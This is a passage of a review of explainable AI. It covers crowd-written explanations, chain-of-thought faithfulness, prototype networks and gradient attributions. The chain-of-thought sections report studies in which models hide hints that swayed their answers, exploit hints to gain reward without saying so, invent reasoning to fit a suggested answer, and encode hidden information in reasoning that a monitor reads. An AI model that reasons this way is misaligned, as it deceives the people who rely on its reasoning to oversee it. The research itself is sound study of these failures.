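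The controller's map may also highlight regions that had no effect on the driving. In earlier work, Kim and Canny filtered such maps by testing which highlighted areas affected the steering, and this removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. Kim and colleagues left this filter out of the 2018 system and recommended it for future work. Without it, an aligned generator can follow the map faithfully and still mention an object that did not affect the driving.

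Someone could test the sentence directly by editing the red light out of the video and checking whether the controller still brakes. The automatic scores and the judges' ratings measure plausibility. Drawing on the controller's state made the explanations more plausible to people, which Kim and colleagues call a good sign. It suggests that this controller often attended to things a person would mention. But if a controller had learned to brake for something absurd, a faithful explanation would score badly on both measures.

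### Explaining before deciding

A more radical way to make a sentence the cause of a decision is to generate the sentence first and base the decision on it alone. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried this in *e-SNLI* on natural language inference. In this task, a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise that an adult is holding a stick contradicts the hypothesis that the adult is walking away empty-handed.

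SNLI, the standard collection for this task, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. A network that reads only the hypothesis finds the right label 67% of the time, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Explaining the label from the hypothesis alone is much harder. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to do this and gave its first 100 explanations a total of 6.83 points, counting partial credit. A similar network trained only to give labels got 66 of the same 100 right.

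To build their e-SNLI corpus, Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers each sentence pair with its correct label and asked them to highlight the words that mattered and write an explanation using them. For one pair, about an adult with a stick, the explanation was that holding a stick means using one's hands. Many workers used formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these formulas and had the matching explanations, 11% of the total, rewritten. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, they still judged 9.62% to be wrong.

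Their first system predicts a label and then generates an explanation for it. The generator receives the classifier's representation of the two sentences and the predicted label, which it uses as the first word of the explanation. The system chose the right label 83.96% of the time, almost the same as the 84.01% it reached without a generator. The researchers read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Among the 80 pairs that the system labeled correctly, 34.68% of the explanations were correct.

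As with PJ-X, an explanation written after the answer is no evidence of how the classifier reached it. When Camburu and colleagues tested the system on MultiNLI, a collection with many other kinds of writing, it chose the right label 57.16% of the time. But in the sample they read, only 1.92% of the explanations that accompanied a correct label were correct. Most of the rest were nonsense or off topic.

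Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, training one network to write an explanation without being given the label and another to choose the label from the explanation alone. This is possible because human explanations usually reveal the label. A network given only those explanations identified the correct label 96.83% of the time.

Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. Only part of that gain came from the order, because the better system also used attention. Without attention, the share was 49.8%. Camburu and colleagues had also selected these systems for the quality of their explanations, and the earlier one for the accuracy of its labels.

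Here the sentence does cause the label, because the second network, which chooses the label, receives only that sentence. Camburu and colleagues argued that this gives more reason to trust that a correct label rests on the right reasons. Yet on pairs the system labelled correctly, its explanations earned less than two-thirds of the marks, even with partial credit. The second network therefore often got the right label from a faulty explanation.

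### When the wording gives the answer away

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) offers an explanation for this. A network that has to explain the correct label must first work out, in some form, which label is correct. It then writes a sentence in the style that people use for that label. The next network only has to recognise the style, since "just because" points to neutral and "cannot" to contradiction, whatever the rest of the sentence says. The sentence then causes the label through its style rather than its meaning, and the first network made the actual decision before writing it.

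One system writes three explanations for every pair of sentences, one arguing for each label. Another network then scores each explanation together with the pair, and the system chooses the label with the highest score. Because every label gets an explanation in its own style, style alone should no longer reveal which label is right.

To test whether the decisions depended on the explanations, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from a different pair of sentences. For example, an argument about a man leaning on a truck could accompany a sentence about firefighters. The first version's accuracy dropped only from 91.6% to 88.1%, because its scoring network used another shortcut. It identified the label from the explanation's style, then checked that label against the original sentences without using the explanation's content.

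Kumar and Talukdar retrained the network with mismatched explanations as examples to reject. The same test then reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to random guessing among three labels. This is good evidence that the decision depends on whether the explanation fits the pair. They add that the network may have learned other shortcuts that this test does not detect.

A cruder test had given the opposite impression because the first version was relying on the style of its explanations. With the two original sentences removed and only the explanations left, that version still had 69.4% accuracy and the retrained one 46.1%, which made the first version seem to rely more on its explanations.

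Another version of the system chose its label without reading any explanation, then displayed the one written for that label. When its label was correct, people judged the explanation correct 90.44% of the time, compared with 90.55% for the retrained system. Someone reading the explanations could not tell which system had used them to choose its label.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

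Current language models can write an explanation without a separate generator. They often produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps leading to an answer. The model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so the steps can influence the answer. But unlike the second network of Camburu and colleagues, a language model also receives the question, so it can compute its answer directly from the question and write steps that have little to do with that computation.

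Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer. As *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment, they added hints toward a particular answer to the prompt, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that models led to a wrong answer still wrote detailed arguments for it.

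An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the experiment. The researchers compared similar questions that differed in the planted feature. If the answer changes with the feature and the reasoning never mentions it, the answer can't depend on the written steps alone. The title makes clear that its author thinks people have concluded too much from such findings, but the essay acknowledges that this one rules out a simple chain from question to reasoning to answer.

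In 2025, Anthropic applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Young, the study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge and examined the cases where the hint influenced the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer, so length does not show that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

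Chen and colleagues also tested whether training would increase disclosure. Rewarding a model for correct outcomes increased it modestly at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. In other experiments, models learned in training to exploit hints to collect a reward, but they mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

### How much the disclosure rate depends on the test

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. He counted a model as influenced when it switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relation to this share.

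In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, and he suggests that the model may have been updated between the studies and that his criterion for an acknowledgment was broader. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how often the model is honest about its reasons.

Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment is difficult. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He compared its verdicts with those of a procedure that first looked for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. He did not check either method against human judgements.

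| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | According to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

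The gap for the professor is probably so large because a model's explanation can mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer. A word search counts that as disclosure. A stricter judge may reasonably not count it, because those reasons could be rationalizations of an answer that the professor's opinion caused.

Most users will see even less than these figures suggest. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a model trained to give brief answers may simply leave out most of its reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

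An omission is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it first appears. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2026 paper in which Zaman and Srivastava argue that a missing cue may mean only that the written reasoning is incomplete, because the model could write only a limited amount. The steps it did write may still have contributed to the answer. This is a fair objection to calling the whole text unfaithful, but it is little help to someone who needs to know about the influence the text leaves out.

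Training seems to matter. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned influential cues significantly more often than ordinary language models did, and suggested that the way developers reward models may explain the difference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, without planted hints.

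### An account of addition that does not match the addition

Hints show that an explanation is missing something, but not what the model computed instead. Another 2025 Anthropic study tried to trace the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent recognisable things such as "a number ending in 6", and followed how one feature influenced the next.

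Researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another part produced the last digit, having in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. A sum of about 92 that ends in 5 must be 95, which was the model's answer. When asked how it had got this answer, the model generated an explanation in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

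The model described the method schools teach for addition, which gives the right result, but the researchers found nothing like it in the trace. The model had learned to add from one kind of feedback and to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and its training did not require its explanations to match how it added.

The model gave this account only after it had answered, but steps written before an answer can also misreport how the model reached it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites cases from the same study in which the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. One involved the cosine of a large number, which the model could not compute directly. The prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the trace, the model divided 4 by 5 and then presented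 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, however, it did take the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

The method recovers only part of what happens inside the network, and the researchers chose examples where they already suspected what they would find. The study therefore cannot establish how often chains of thought are invented, but it shows that an invented one can look the same as a faithful one.

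### When the model needs the text

Against the sceptics, the square root example suggests that written reasoning may be a good guide when the model actually uses it. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks the more practical question of whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. Its experiments suggest that it might. METR prefers to treat the text as a scratchpad where the model tracks a long calculation or plan, rather than as an account of its own thinking.

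If a model can't do a task without writing down intermediate results, a monitor may be able to read those results. But when a multiple-choice question includes a hint that gives the answer, the model can follow the hint without writing down any steps.

Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, put mistakes into it or rephrased it, and found in 2023 that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, checks whether the rest of the text follows them, and relates the result to the difficulty of the task. If a model goes on to the correct answer as though the error were not there, it was not relying on that step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a similar effect without interference.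 In multi-step mathematics problems, models often make a mistake in the written steps, never correct it in writing, and still give the right answer.

Most of the newest results indicate that a model's use of its written reasoning depends more on whether it needs that reasoning than on how large the model is. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem takes more computation and when they have been trained specifically to reason, whereas larger models without that training tend to bypass it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as well as work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has reached its answer.

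A correct answer is not a reliable sign that the reasoning was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between correctness and faithfulness across models and datasets. However, its measure of unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). If that holds more widely, explanations are least dependable when the model is uncertain, which is when users have most reason to consult them.

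Reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, as The Stack noted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

METR's argument also holds only if the text means the same thing to the model as to the reader. Kumar and Talukdar's first system depended heavily on its explanations, but for their style rather than their content. Something similar is possible in a chain of thought. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded information in reasoning that looked ordinary to a human reader. Deleting such reasoning would change the answer, so a test of whether the model needed it would give a misleadingly reassuring result.

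## Networks that compute the prediction from readable parts

The systems described so far produced a sentence alongside a decision or before it, but left unclear how the sentence and the decision were connected. Two designs from June 2018 did without the sentence and made the network's last step simple enough to read. Both networks first turn the input into a few quantities that are supposed to be meaningful to a person, then multiply each quantity by a weight and add the results. The explanation lists the terms of that sum.

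### A linear model with weights that depend on the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the ordinary linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the products. People can read this model because the inputs are measured quantities, the sign and size of each weight show how its input affects the prediction, and each input's contribution stays separate from the others. But the model is too rigid for tasks such as recognising images.

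They therefore replaced both halves of each product with the output of a network. One network, the concept encoder, computes k concept values h₁(x) to hₖ(x) from the input x. Another computes a weight θᵢ(x) for each concept from the same input. The score for a class is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Suppose such a network uses three concepts to decide whether a handwritten digit is a 7. The table gives invented values for two images that are nearly identical, except that the bar at the top is slightly fainter in the second.

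| Concept | Value, image 1 | Weight | Contribution | Value, image 2 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Top bar | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.10 |
| Score for "7" | | | 2.70 | | | 2.55 |

Both sums are correct, and the scores are close, as they should be for two nearly identical images. But the first explanation is mainly the diagonal stroke, and the second is mainly the bar. With the first image's weights, the second image would also have scored 2.55. A network that can choose new weights for every input can produce almost any explanation, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints it is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

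Their remedy is a penalty during training:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖.

The first term, ∇ₓf(x), is the actual rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Jₕ(x) contains the rates at which the concept values change, so the second term is the rate at which the score would change if the weights stayed fixed. The difference between the terms is the change due to shifting weights. In the second image, a weight of 3.0 implies that losing another 0.1 of the bar would lower the score by 0.3. If the score would actually fall by only 0.15, the penalty is positive, and training pushes the weights towards the network's actual behaviour. A constant λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy.

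The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on easy images. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the network was right 99.11% of the time without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered normal for a network of that size. On data about criminal defendants, labelled with risk scores from COMPAS, a private company's program, the network reached 82.02% and logistic regression reached 78.54%. Logistic regression is itself a linear model, so this comparison can't show how much accuracy the readable form loses relative to a black box.

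To measure stability, they searched near each input for the small change that altered the explanation most. Their network was much more stable than the post-hoc methods they compared it with, including the surrogate method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that DARPA had cited. In one example, noise changed the probability of the predicted digit by at most 0.0001 but visibly altered the post-hoc explanations. The network had an advantage because it was trained for stability. However, the search favoured the other methods, because it could try only 40 to 200 variations for each of them and probably missed their worst cases. The comparison is less clear where the network had learned its own concepts, because the test divides the change in the network's explanation by the change in concept values, but divides the change in the other methods' explanations by the change in pixels.

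### Naming what the network has learned

A trained network does not come with labels for its concepts, as the invented table did. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the concept encoder to use few concepts at a time and to keep enough information for another network to reconstruct the image. To find out what a concept means, a person looks at the training images where it is strongest and guesses. One concept in the digit network seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes. The CIFAR-10 concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. They helped to explain one mistake, in which the network classified a deer as a ship, apparently because the background was blue.

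*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) omits the learned encoder, partly because explanations by concepts are "often dubious", and applies the weights directly to the inputs. This is reasonable when every input is meaningful on its own, but a weight on a single pixel explains very little.

Another approach keeps the learned features and describes them with rules. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) does this for tables of data. It trains an ordinary network and then splits the network's last internal layer into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program looks for a short rule that describes the rows where a feature is strongest.

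The network predicted about as well as the ordinary network it was built from. Its macro F1, which weights every class equally, was equal or higher on six of seven datasets and 0.001 lower on the other. XGBoost, a strong black-box method that combines many decision trees, scored higher than the network on six of the seven, by 0.004 to 0.064.

The rules are less satisfactory. On a census dataset, one feature's rule described women of 18 or younger who worked at most 24 hours a week, but it covered only 24% of the people for whom that feature was strongly active. The program found no rule for some of the features the network uses. On a dataset about forest cover, an average of 115 features were active in each decision. The sum is inherently interpretable, but the rules that describe its terms play no part in computing it. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are post-hoc and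 not always complete.

### Comparing a bird with birds seen in training

The other design from 2018, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), shows a picture where a self-explaining network would need a name. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, had in mind how a birdwatcher might say that a bird's head looks like that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. ProtoPNet classifies the same 200 bird species as the sentence-writing system of Hendricks and colleagues.

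An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for every species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between a cell's list and a prototype, their similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. With ε at 0.0001, for example, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, and an exact match gives 9.21. ProtoPNet keeps only the best-matching cell for each prototype, multiplies the 2,000 similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

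In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to one of that species' prototypes, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. If both weights were 1, those matches would add 10.891 to the species' score. For each prototype, the user sees the photograph with a box around the matching part, the training photograph that the prototype came from, and the similarity.

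Training has three stages:

1. The image network and the prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. Besides penalising wrong answers, training pulls some part of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other species.
2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. This lets ProtoPNet show the prototype as a real piece of a photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only slightly, predictions that were correct by a wide enough margin stay the same.
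3. The final weights learn while everything else is frozen. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments of the kind "it is this species because it does not resemble that one".

The table compares ProtoPNet's accuracy with that of ordinary networks of the same type, all trained on photographs cropped to the bird.

| Underlying image network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
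|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet did better with the two older networks and worse with the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black-box model on cropped photographs. The combined network still sums similarities, but it has three times as many prototypes to read.

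Later versions may have removed even this gap. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) replace the three stages with one by fixing the prototypes in advance as mutually perpendicular directions, several per species, and training the image network to match them. They report that OPAL consistently outperformed the corresponding ordinary networks and did best among the interpretable models on most of five collections, which covered birds, cars, dogs, pets and flowers.

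### What looks similar to the network

Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods because it uses its explanations to classify. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by construction. The third depends on the image network that produces the lists of numbers, and that network is as much a black box as any other. By contrast, a person can check each condition in a rule list.

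Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the explanation makes sense only if the network treats two patches as similar whenever a person would, and only then. They tested both conditions.

They first took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to notice, at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. They chose the noise to make a prototype match a different part of the photograph. In their leading example, the bird's stomach became a better match for a prototype of a head than the bird's own head. The predicted species in their examples remained correct, but the explanation became absurd. They then tested 200 photographs on each of two networks. They could move the match for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other.

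Someone has to design that noise, and researchers already knew that neural networks were vulnerable to such attacks, so Hoffmann and colleagues did not find the result very surprising. In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a change that people barely notice. Three ProtoPNets trained on this collection were right 80% to 82% of the time when the test photographs of those species were compressed too. On the original test photographs, accuracy fell to 45% to 50%.

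The networks had evidently learned to recognise half of the species from traces of compression. Their explanations still showed one piece of a bird beside another, with nothing to suggest that compression mattered. A person would notice an absurd match between birds, but probably not between medical scans, where images of different diseases might come from different machines.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to repair both faults. Training on deliberately disturbed photographs cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. Compressing random training photographs of every species worked better against the second fault. Accuracy was then 74% to 78% on both kinds of test photograph, and the similarities varied less, but the problem remained.

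### Asking people about the matches

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), fifty crowd workers judged such matches themselves. They saw a photograph of a bird and four possible predictions, each with its matched prototypes but without the species name, and chose the one they thought was correct. For photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another group, who saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, chose correctly 71.2% of the time. The displays were too different to compare the methods fairly, but these results give no sign that a built-in explanation is easier to use.

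When workers saw only one prediction and its explanation, they believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. They also rated how similar each matched pair looked. The rank correlations between their ratings and the network's similarities were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither correlation was statistically significant, which at these sizes means there were few data points. The results therefore don't establish that people and the network systematically disagree, but they also provide no evidence of the agreement that the explanation requires.

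ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, gave a clearer result. The correlation was 0.06, and people chose the right species only 33.8% of the time. They understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of the questions about an ordinary one correctly, so they probably had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

Users also can't tell from a matched pair whether the colour, the shape or something else made the two similar. To address this, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes adding an explanation of each prototype after ProtoPNet has learned it. These explanations may well be useful, but they are post-hoc, and ProtoPNet's appeal was that it didn't need post-hoc explanations.

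Newer image networks, trained on very large collections before being adapted to a task, seem to produce more coherent prototypes. In *Tell me why* (2025), people looked at 50 examples for each prototype of such a network, and on average 86% of a prototype's examples belonged to one category, such as beaks or breasts. One prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as a photographer's signature, the kind of unwanted cue an explanation should expose. The study did not test whether the prototypes help people judge a prediction.

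### Evidence from outside the box

A box around the bird's head can also mislead, because the evidence may not have come only from the head. Many recent prototype networks use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between all of them at each layer. By the last layer, the numbers stored for the head may contain information about the wings, the feet or the background.

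Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much these networks depend on the image outside the regions named in their explanations. They processed each region separately, with the rest of the image removed, and combined the results as before. Accuracy on the 200 bird species fell by 33 percentage points for the two least affected networks, by 40 to 48 for transformer versions of ProtoPNet and a close relative, and by 82 for ProtoViT.

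Part of the drop could come from testing the networks on isolated regions, which were absent from their training data. But retraining the last layers on isolated regions reversed only some of the drop. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the image's average colour, and the existing networks still assigned that part 75% to 95% of its original evidence.

One way to prevent this is to restrict how patches exchange information. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) let a single summary collect information from the patches, while the patches receive none from one another through attention. The score for a class is then an exact sum of one contribution per patch. They describe the trade-off in performance as reasonable. But the attention weights still sum to one across the patches, so changing one patch can alter the contributions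 of the others.

IsoPartFormer, the network built by Tomczyk and colleagues, divides the object into six parts without needing anyone to label them and processes each part alone. Because some evidence depends on how parts go together, it also processes each of the 15 possible pairs and outputs a separate term for each. The score is the sum of up to 21 terms, and each term depends only on the pixels it is credited to.

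When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part, IsoPartFormer kept 3% of the evidence for it. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks. They also report that IsoPartFormer was more accurate, on average over 11 image collections, than the interpretable networks that let information leak between parts. Its main version uses a very large image network, so the design alone does not explain its accuracy.

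IsoPartFormer shows where the evidence came from, but not what the network detected there. A transformer turns the pixels of the head into numbers, as ProtoPNet's image network did, and traces of JPEG compression inside the head would still count as evidence from the head. The network compares the head with prototypes that are learned lists of numbers. The user sees the same part in training photographs of the predicted species, but these photographs only illustrate the species, and the network did not compare the head with them.

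## Methods that explain a finished model

ProtoPNet and the other networks built from readable parts can explain only their own predictions, so an organisation that already has an accurate model would have to train a new one to get such explanations. By 2018 it could instead apply a post-hoc method to its existing model. Most post-hoc methods are attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to one prediction. For a photograph, these numbers form a saliency map.

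Different methods often give different numbers for the same prediction. A function small enough to work out by hand shows why:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂².

Suppose the input is (1, 1), where f is 1. Several methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where f is 0. Although the formula is transparent, it is not obvious how much of the change from 0 to 1 to credit to each variable, because removing either one would make f 0, but x₂ appears twice in the formula.

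### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how sensitive a network's score for a label is to each pixel. In a linear model, this sensitivity is the size of the pixel's weight. A deep network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it for images close to a given photograph. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, the rates ∂S/∂xᵢ at which the score S changes with each pixel value xᵢ.

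Training uses a procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to compute how quickly the network's error changes with each weight. To explain a prediction, a program keeps the weights fixed and works back to the pixels in a single pass, computing how quickly the output changes with each pixel value. Each pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs of the three rates and use the largest as the pixel's brightness in a map. They also used these maps to locate objects in a competition, although their network had learned only from image labels, not object positions. Their method failed on 46.4% of the test photographs, compared with 29.9% for the winner. It succeeded on more than half, so the bright pixels often lay on the object.

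For the example function, the rates of change are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 2). If x₂ rises by 0.01, f rises by about 0.02. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it does not divide the value of f between x₁ and x₂.

Gradient times input is meant to do that by multiplying each rate by the input's value. In a linear model with no constant term, the products add up to the score. In the example, the products are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but f is 1. The sum is three times f because f is the product of three factors, x₁, x₂ and x₂, and the method assigns the whole of f to each factor. It also assigns zero to any input whose value is zero, such as a black pixel.

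Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Many networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops at any unit whose sum was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops wherever the rate coming back from the output is negative:

Rᵢₙ = Rₒᵤₜ if z > 0 and Rₒᵤₜ > 0, and otherwise 0,

where z is the unit's sum, Rₒᵤₜ is the signal arriving from the output side and Rᵢₙ is the signal passed on towards the pixels. Take the function ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1). Its gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), so the evidence against the label disappears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this a clear drawback. A more basic doubt comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, who found that the method's maps hardly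 changed when they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It is for convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over a picture. In the last convolutional layer, each detector k produces a grid Aₖ that records how strongly it responded in each part of the photograph. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the label's score over that grid to get a weight ωₖ, then computes

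map = ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ).

Suppose one detector responds to cat faces and has a weight of 0.5 for the label "cat", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where their responses are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. The map is coarse because the last layer's grid has far fewer cells than the photograph has pixels. The method also works for networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

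### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a serious weakness of the gradient with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x no credit, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. A network that gives a label a probability close to 1 can behave the same way, because small changes to the photograph barely affect the label's score.

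Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For x₁ · x₂², the line consists of the points (α, α), where the gradient is (α², 2α²). Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives attributions of 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂, which add up to 1, the actual change in f. The attributions always add up to the change in f, a property called completeness. In the flat example, x gets the full 1.

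A program can't compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it adds up gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation network required 100 to 1,000. Developers can check whether the attributions add up to the change in the score and, if not, use more points.

Researchers used the method to find faults in networks. One network, which classified questions by the type of answer they called for, had learned to associate the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

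Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by axioms because they could not find a convincing experimental test. When a test on altered images gave an odd result, the cause could be the alteration, the model or the attribution method. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets some credit. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every possible input.

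Implementation invariance is a questionable requirement for faithful explanations because it relies on the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement, so it cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal steps.

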